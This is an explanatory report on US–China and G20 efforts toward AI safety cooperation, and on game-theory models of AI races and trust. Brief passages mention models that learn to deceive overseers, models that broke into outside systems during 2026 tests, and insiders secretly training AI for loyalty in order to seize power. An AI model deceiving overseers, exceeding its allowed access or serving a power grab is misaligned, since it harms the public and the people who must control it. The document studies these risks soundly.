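# International collaboration on advanced AI: trust, treaty durability and enforcement

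## The rivals, what they could share, and what they have agreed so far

In international collaboration on advanced AI, companies and governments that compete to build the most capable AI systems try to share safety work or accept common limits. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time. Safety work covers the research, tests, tools and incident reports that help people keep those systems under control or prevent their misuse. A project is any company, government programme or consortium that builds frontier AI.

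Two projects that fear the same accident have a reason to help each other. If one discovers that a certain kind of training teaches models to deceive their overseers, the other would want to know before training its own. But such knowledge usually has uses beyond safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes a better product, and a frank account of how a model failed a test can reveal something about how it was built. Each project may therefore fear that if it shares its findings, the other will give nothing back and use the time saved to pull ahead. If both act on that fear, neither shares its work, and each runs risks that the other could have helped it avoid.

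Most of the important AI projects are in the United States and China. In a May 2026 television interview included in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading companies. He put China substantially behind, but said it had a very advanced industry of its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among China's best-known developers. These companies compete with domestic rivals as well as across the Pacific, so there are two rivalries to manage, one between firms and one between states. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that frontier AI runs on, and China wants those restrictions lifted. Britain has a smaller role, mainly through its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models.

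### Five forms of cooperation

The loosest way for rivals to cooperate is to exchange information they already have, such as a testing method or news of an accident. Each side chooses what to share and can stop at any time. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that American and Chinese officials could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. He says they should not share their methods for prompting models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. He also wants the government to involve the companies, since officials may not notice when they are giving away a trade secret.

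Common tests require more cooperation, because both sides must run the same evaluations or agree to accept each other's results. Each side can then interpret a bad score from the other. Singer compared such tests to pre-sale crash tests for cars, but conceded that they are immature and mostly unstandardised in both countries. There is some evidence that the two countries' testing can converge. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that its results resembled Anthropic's.

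In joint research, people from both projects work on the same unsolved problem and share the answer. They also learn each other's skills and habits, which they keep even if the partnership breaks down.

With agreed limits, each side promises not to do something it could do, such as training a model above a certain size or letting a machine control a certain weapon. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, is one such limit, and leading American companies were debating it in public by late 2026. Each party gives up an advantage by accepting a limit, so each needs some way of knowing that the other is keeping to it.

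The closest form of collaboration is a merged project, in which rivals pool their staff, chips and models in a single consortium, much as European states pooled their particle physics at CERN. The members no longer race each other, but they also give up the independent projects they could fall back on, so it matters a great deal who controls the consortium.

Scholars in China and the United States want to begin with looser forms of cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao proposed technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would add mutual exchange on red-teaming and deepfake detection, but insisted on reciprocity,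 saying that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review procedures that the United States alone had defined. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, likewise suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of the choice. Suppose projects A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to share or withhold their safety work. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

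| Prisoner's dilemma | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. A therefore does better to withhold whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both withhold and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing. Reassurance does not help, because a project that is certain of its rival's goodwill still does better by taking the rival's work and giving nothing back.

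The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, differs in one respect that changes everything:

| Assurance game | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B. It gets 4 rather than 3 by sharing when B shares, and 2 rather than 0 by withholding when B withholds. There are two stable outcomes: both share, or both withhold, which is worse for both. Neither project wants to exploit the other, but they can still end up withholding if they doubt each other. A project that shares alone gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by withholding, and that loss is its exposure. Whether it takes the risk depends on its trust, meaning its estimate of the probability that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit it.

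Which table fits depends on what a lead is worth compared with the danger. A government that thinks the winner takes the prize, and that accidents are unlikely or containable, is in the prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks a loss of control anywhere would hurt everyone is closer to the assurance game, because a lead is worth little if the rival is heading for disaster. Politicians move between these two views. Asked about guardrails after the Beijing summit of May 2026, President Donald Trump said it was "a little hard" to call for them "when we are competing with each other", and a moment later said "we want to have some guardrails". Before the same summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Singer offers better evidence than an ambassador's slogan. Chinese institutions had begun to spend money on safety, which suggested to Singer that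 the belief in extreme risks was no longer one-sided.

Repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the projects meet repeatedly, and each shares for as long as the other does. A project that withholds gains 2 points once, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Its partner then stops sharing, so it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, and the first of those rounds cancels the gain. With these payoffs, sharing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always better than even.

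People keep agreements when they expect to need each other later. This argument depends on two conditions, and AI strains both. First, each side has to notice when the other cheats, which is difficult when a partner withholds a research result that nobody else knows exists. Second, both sides have to expect to need each other again, and a project that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may believe it won't need its partner after that.

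### The United States and China, 2024–2026

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. They produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted US export controls on chips lifted. Geopolitechs similarly reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the technology ministries. The two governments made no deal to ease the chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Singer thought they should not make one in 2026 either.

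Singer counts the Geneva meeting as a failure, while Geopolitechs treats it as preparation for later talks, held at a bad time in the relationship. The two sources disagree partly over how much credit Geneva deserves for a statement made six months later. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, held their last meeting, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima. The White House announced that both sides saw a need to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under "human control". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally said so, and *China-US launch AI dialogue* counts it as a product of the Geneva talks.

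The Lima statement is an agreed limit, the fourth of the five forms, and the two governments reached it before they had any regular exchange of information. They could probably agree this early because the statement required little of them. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and neither had to open a command centre to the other's inspectors. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argued that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides still have to settle which uses are acceptable, and should then bring in the other nuclear powers.

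Formal talks on AI risk then lapsed until 2026. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving them and negotiated mainly about chips.

They resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and Bessent had both talked about it on television. Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. Beijing confirmed neither the subject nor the timetable. When an interviewer asked Trump whether guardrails might follow, he answered "That could be." Some news aggregators wrongly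 reported that the leaders had signed a safety pact.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but the Treasury and the commerce ministry were in charge of this one. Including AI in the trade negotiations gave it a regular place on a working agenda, but also put it next to tariffs, where either side could more easily use it as a bargaining chip.

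Xi's state visit to Washington that same week produced the firmest result so far. Both governments announced in writing that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) printed the two texts together, and they match closely except in one word. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that the two sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one government has announced.

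The channel is comparable to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. That was still so almost two months later, on 17 November, when EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what either side must report, or what should happen after a warning. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could misread a technical failure as an attack. Xiao had raised the same danger in May. It had become less hypothetical since then, because several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests in 2026. A hotline lets a government explain such an accident within minutes, but the other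 government still has to believe the explanation. That will be easier if the two have already agreed on what an accident looks like.

Separately, China's foreign ministry said in September that China and the US had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent raised expectations again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the coming dialogue would include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Sharing practices for pre-release testing would move the two countries towards the second form of cooperation. But China's public summary of the September agreement had listed no such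 topics, so this was an American forecast of the agenda. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The positions are closer than they sound, since a president can refuse worldwide regulation and still accept a bilateral understanding. They also suit each country's place in the race, because a shared limit on the pace of development would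 favour China, which is behind, over the United States.

The most far-reaching claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments adopted it, this rule would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But Bessent applied the rule to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to the launch of a "major military operation" in another. Only the broader version would cover an air-defence battery that has to fire within seconds, so a written agreement would have to specify which applies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, may describe the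 same understanding under another name. Both reports deserve much less weight than the September channel, which each government announced itself.

According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Ng also quoted the consultant George Chen, who expected the two governments to start with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results build trust. His reasoning is that of a repeated game in which the first rounds have low stakes. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group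 of 20 (G20) summit in Miami.

### Britain's plan for a compact

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

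On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and outlined what it would contain. It would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Finally, the public should have good reason to be confident that AI serves good ends such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

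The second and third guardrails are the practical ones, extending information exchange and common tests from two countries to about twenty. Britain can contribute to both. Burnham offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Any government would accept the aim of the first guardrail, but developers cannot yet guarantee that they will meet it. The announcement contains no capability threshold or penalty, and it leaves open who would choose the independent experts. Cai had said that China would not simply accept American terms on that point.

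The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Trump had spoken against global rules eleven days before Burnham's announcement. On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relayed a Politico report on the obstacles, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The headline describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a fallback agreement among whichever states choose to join. Such a coalition could still write standards and share incident reports, but without Washington and Beijing it would lack the governments with authority over most frontier projects.

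## When competitors gain from cooperating

Two rivals' payoffs determine whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and payoffs can change. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why companies that would all prefer to build AI carefully might still cut corners. They looked for changes to the payoffs that would make cooperation more likely.

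The paper starts with ordinary product safety. A drug company that rushes a dangerous medicine to market faces regulators, lawsuits and lost customers. These pressures are weaker on an AI company. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Meanwhile, arriving first may bring users, data and skilled staff that latecomers can't get. The paper acknowledges that this last assumption may be wrong, because latecomers do better in many industries. If so, companies have less reason to hurry, and the problem is smaller.

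### The five factors

In the same assurance game with companies as the players, A gets 4 if both share, 0 if only A shares, 3 if only B shares and 2 if neither does. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will share, it expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 from sharing and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from withholding, so it withholds. A small change in any one of the five factors could reverse that decision.

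| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | A expects from sharing | A expects from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| High trust | A is more confident that B will cooperate | Chance rises from 60% to 70% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
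| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival pays less | 3 becomes 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | 2 becomes 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The upside grows if the two companies can combine their findings to fix a fault that neither could fix alone. A can lower its exposure by sharing work with little commercial value. The advantage of defecting falls if customers or regulators punish a company that skimps on safety. The shared downside grows if carelessness on both sides would cause an accident that hurts both, but this affects the companies' decision only if they believe it.

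Which factor is most worth changing depends on how much trust there already is. Upside and advantage matter to A only if B cooperates, while exposure and the shared downside matter only if B doesn't. If A gave B just a 20% chance of cooperating, a one-point cut in exposure would be worth 0.8 to A and an extra point of upside only 0.2. Rivals who distrust each other should therefore work on limiting losses before they promise each other larger gains. (The payoffs also determine the minimum trust that A needs before it will share.)

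The factors also affect each other. If B can see that A has less to gain from cheating, B has more reason to trust A, and A can expect better treatment in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. A close race makes several factors worse at once, because a small betrayal may be enough to take the lead and both companies know it. OpenAI addressed this in 2018 by publicly promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The promise lowers a rival's exposure only if the rival expects OpenAI to judge it worthy of help.

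Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete hard. Askell and colleagues ask only that each company keep spending an acceptable amount on safety, and they point to the American nuclear power industry, where operators inspect each other's plants through a joint institute. They also admit that their either-or choice is too simple, because companies can cooperate by degrees, neglect safety without meaning to, or disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

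### How much safety a lead can buy

The five factors help explain whether a company cooperates, but not how far it will cut safety if it doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and four things decide what happens:

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI.
- **Safety level** is a number from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster, if that team wins.
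- **The winner** is the team with the highest score, where the score is capability minus safety level. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- **Enmity** measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds itself, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins. At enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

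Suppose all capabilities are public. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability D, and the enmity e. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − D. If it does, it wins, and its prize is worth just under s − D, because that is now its chance of avoiding disaster. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the second team. So the second team has no reason to overtake as long as

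s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to pass it. Under the paper's formula, it therefore chooses a safety level of D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6. It goes no higher because the second team would then gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8, for example, the second team would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by holding back, but almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning. At 0.6, both choices are worth about 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking.

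Under the formula, if two teams are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, they give up all safety to compete and disaster is certain. In reality, neither team could measure the gap so exactly or be sure that the higher score would win. But the formula shows why reducing hostility can help as much as extending a lead, because halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

More competitors also make the public race more dangerous, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster rises from two in three with two teams to five in six with five teams. This is one reason Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

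### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

In the model, letting rivals see each other's progress does not necessarily reduce the risk of disaster, although we might expect it to make them less prone to panic. The table shows the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas for two settings.

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
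|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it might spoil a victory the team would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. But the stronger team wins, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous condition in the first setting. In the second, where the teams are weaker and less hostile to each other, public knowledge reduces the danger, because a weak team that can see it is well ahead no longer needs to take risks.

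The dangerous knowledge here is how far along the rival is. A detailed report on a new model's abilities reveals this, but a testing method or news of an accident, which the US–China incident channel is meant to carry, need not.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck. The state with the higher score doesn't always win. Its chance depends on its margin and on decisiveness, the paper's term for how reliably the better performance wins. With a margin of 0.3, the chance of winning is 57% at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at a decisiveness of 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level becomes the lead divided by enmity, as in the 2013 model.

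Luck makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so hardly improves its chances of winning. With luck included, public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In the case the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes worse once decisiveness exceeds about 6.

So it matters how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when they are improving an existing technology. Frontier models mostly descend from earlier models, which suggests that the AI race is relatively decisive and that openness about capabilities is therefore riskier. The atomic bomb went through a similar change. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons,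 and physicists in several countries still published key results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a weapon, and they were working fast and in secret.

The paper's other historical examples are suggestive but don't amount to a test. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The paper treats this as a race with private information, in which a state that wrongly thought it was weak took risks. It treats the space race, which began when the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite, as a race with public information between close rivals. But Sputnik was launched in the same month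 as Khrushchev's boast, so the American reactions to the two are hard to separate.

One extension of the model fits AI particularly well. It includes disasters caused by projects that eventually lose, which are possible because projects run risky experiments throughout a race. In this version, states generally spend less on safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. But weak states take more care if each state knows only its own capability and enmity is below 1, because their safety now matters to them even if they lose.

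### Laggards that gamble

In the 2013 model, a bigger lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) found an important exception by modeling the race over time. In each period, both states may learn more about the technology, and each then decides whether to wait or deploy some version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so deploying it carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

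A state that is behind can win only by deploying something at the limit of its knowledge. If it catches up, it can get the same power from a version it understands better. Catching up can therefore make the race safer, but only if enmity is high and the trailing state's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the trailing state prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish, where the one most tempted to cheat is behind but could still win by cutting across the field. Runners far behind give up, and those neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating.

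China, which Bessent described as well behind the United States but with a very advanced AI industry, could be in this position. American chip controls might then make the race safer if they left China too far behind to gamble, or more dangerous if they left it frustrated but still capable. The draft warns outsiders against trying to adjust the gap and suggests that reducing enmity may be better. It also finds that helping a rival with safety can sometimes make it bolder.

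A laggard may agree to give up one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In the model, when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

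The newest of these models concerns companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to pace frontier AI development. In the model, two firms can each choose any speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety work can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms are level, they can both pause out of self-interest while they are only a little past that threshold, but they race once they are far past it. This gives some support to pacing early. But all-out racing is also an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. Better safety research alone therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, because a firm that expects its rival to race may race too.

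### Bostrom's case for collaboration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, made a broader argument for collaboration in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists five benefits. Projects that are not racing can take more care and share their ideas about safety. Progress slows, which gives everyone more time to respond. Rivals do less damage fighting over the race, and more people share in the rewards.

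Sharing any wealth from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may be easier to negotiate than it sounds. People usually value their first million dollars far more than their hundredth, so if the wealth were enormous, each party could give up a large part of it and lose little that it cared about. Bostrom noted that this argument is limited because future wealth might buy things that people never tire of, such as a longer life. The argument also applies much better to wealth than to power, since a government that wants to dominate its rival can't share that dominance with it.

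Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody knew who would benefit most from it. But people don't yet take the technology seriously at that stage. As a first step he proposed a "common good principle", under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. By 2026 governments took AI very seriously, but much of the early uncertainty about who would benefit had gone. The US and Chinese governments can each work out who a given limit would favour.

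Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the five factors, raised several doubts in the same guide. A secretive international project makes more sense if AI arrives in a sudden leap than if it takes decades of gradual work. Brundage also questioned the race models' assumption that safety always slows a project down. If customers reward careful companies, or if a system has to be dependable to be useful, even a selfish company will invest in safety. This objection is stronger for everyday reliability, which customers will pay for, than for the dangers the race models are about, which customers would never notice before a disaster.

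### The objections to a merged project

In the 2013 model, merging teams usually reduces the danger. But the model assumes that a working AI is a good outcome, at least for whoever controls it, so it can't represent what may be the greatest drawback of a merger, which is that the controllers might use the AI to harm everyone else.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry mainly that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It could keep its best systems for itself, since no rival would be selling something similar. It would also probably work closely with the US government. A small group inside the project might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to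 detect this. At worst, the group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

A merger would also end some useful competition. Companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and try to sell safer products. Hadshar and Davidson call these "races to the top" and are unsure whether they outweigh races to the bottom. They add that regulation could restrain competing companies without merging them, and that teams inside a single project might still race each other.

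Pooling Western chips might extend the American lead over China and allow more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American models. A single project would be easier to guard in some ways, but it would also be a more valuable target.

The project's founders could reduce some of the dangers by limiting its legal powers and letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But unlike pressure from competitors, these safeguards depend on the project's goodwill, and a project that became powerful enough might ignore them. Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, was that centralising would do more harm than good.

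Those objections were to a merger among Western projects. If China joined as well, the objection about provoking an outside rival would no longer apply. The objection about power would become stronger, because no independent project of comparable strength would remain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. Control of a joint project would then be the main thing its members had to negotiate, and they would have to settle it before the project succeeded.

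Rivals can get many of the benefits Bostrom describes without merging. Sharing safety research and agreeing to slow down both reduce the pressure to cut corners, and both leave several independent projects that can watch each other. These looser forms of cooperation are therefore more attractive than a merger, as long as the members can tell whether the others are keeping their word.

### What the models leave out

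Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this as a fair picture of the contest between the United States and China, but concedes that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. These other players matter for any agreement, because if Washington and Beijing accept a limit that slows one American company, its domestic rivals must slow down as well or they will pass it. Extra players don't always make things worse. When Stafford and colleagues added a third state, they found that two leaders and one laggard could be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

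The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In reality, officials in the same government want different things, and in the United States private companies build the technology that the government negotiates about. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modeling domestic politics by assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes more risks when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. They mention prestige only in passing, yet the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on its space agency between 1964 and 1966, largely to beat the Soviet Union. A leader who wants a visible victory may reject a limit that would make the country safer.

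Perhaps the most serious omission is disagreement about the danger. Two recent papers argue that racing is a worse strategy than many governments suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that rivals could use or threaten cyberattacks to stop a leader from pulling far ahead, and that haste makes it more likely that no human group ends up in control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead two states to a moratorium. In its model, the choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of superintelligence and the uncertainty about the technology. But two governments can disagree about each of these factors.

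A small change to the 2013 model shows how much that can matter. Take the leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, whose safety level was 0.6. Suppose the second team thinks any given cut in safety is only half as dangerous as the leader does. The second team would now choose to overtake a leader at 0.6, and would keep doing so until the leader had cut its safety level to 0.3, where even a rival with no precautions could only draw level. The leader ends up at the same safety level as if enmity had doubled, although neither side has become more hostile. Shared evidence about the danger, such as test results that both sides accept, could therefore improve safety as much as a political reconciliation.

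## Trust: what it is and how much is needed

Two rivals who agree about the danger can still fail to cooperate if each doubts what the other wants. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (as quoted by the website E-International Relations), and mistrust as the belief that it would rather take advantage. Such beliefs come in degrees, so trust can be expressed as a probability. If American officials think there is a 70% chance that China prefers mutual restraint to a secret lead, their trust in China on that question is 70%.

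Trust in this sense is different from goodwill. In the assurance game, if A shares, B gets 4 by sharing and 3 by withholding, and these payoffs would be the same even if B detested A. When Trump told Xi that there would be no problem while both men were in charge, he expressed goodwill but revealed little about which outcome either government prefers.

Inspection produces another kind of confidence. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns what a rival is doing without having to assume that the rival wants to cooperate. A party may also rely on the threat of punishment to deter a rival that would like to cheat. Kydd argued that trust plays no part in the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would rather exploit each other and only the fear of retaliation restrains them. But that fear fades if a rival expects to win outright, and inspection stops helping once inspections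 end. A rival that prefers cooperation will keep cooperating in both cases, at least until its preferences change.

### The threshold

Suppose that A, in the assurance game, thinks B will share with probability p. A can expect:

- from sharing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from withholding: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Sharing is at least as good as withholding if 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. This is why A withheld when it gave B a 60% chance of sharing, but shared at 70%.

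Two quantities set the threshold. If B shares, A gains 1 by sharing too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B withholds, A loses 2 by having shared, which is its exposure. The general rule is:

minimum chance = exposure ÷ (exposure + gain)

| What A gets if it shares alone | Exposure | Minimum chance that B shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |

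Limiting exposure can therefore replace trust. In the last row, A loses nothing by sharing even if B is certain to give nothing back. This is useful because A can often reduce its exposure, whereas its trust depends on what it believes about B.

The chance that B shares is usually lower than A's trust in B, because B may want to cooperate but hold back if it doubts A. Suppose A is 80% sure that B prefers cooperation, but thinks a cooperative B would feel safe enough to share only 80% of the time. The chance of B sharing is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is just too low for A to share, even though A largely trusts B. B may be making the same calculation about A, so each side needs to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it.

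Sharing in small steps lowers the threshold much further. Suppose A and B split their exchange into ten equal rounds, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, and a cooperative party stops sharing once the other withholds. If B is an exploiter, A loses 0.2 in the first round and then stops. If B is cooperative, A gets the full 4 by sharing throughout, compared with 2.1 by withholding throughout (0.3 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other nine). Since A risks 0.2 to gain 1.9, it should start sharing if it thinks B is at least 10% likely to be cooperative.

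As in any repeated game, A has to be able to see what B did in each round. Even then, an exploiter could wait to cheat until a round that mattered far more than the rest.

### Concessions that a cheat would not make

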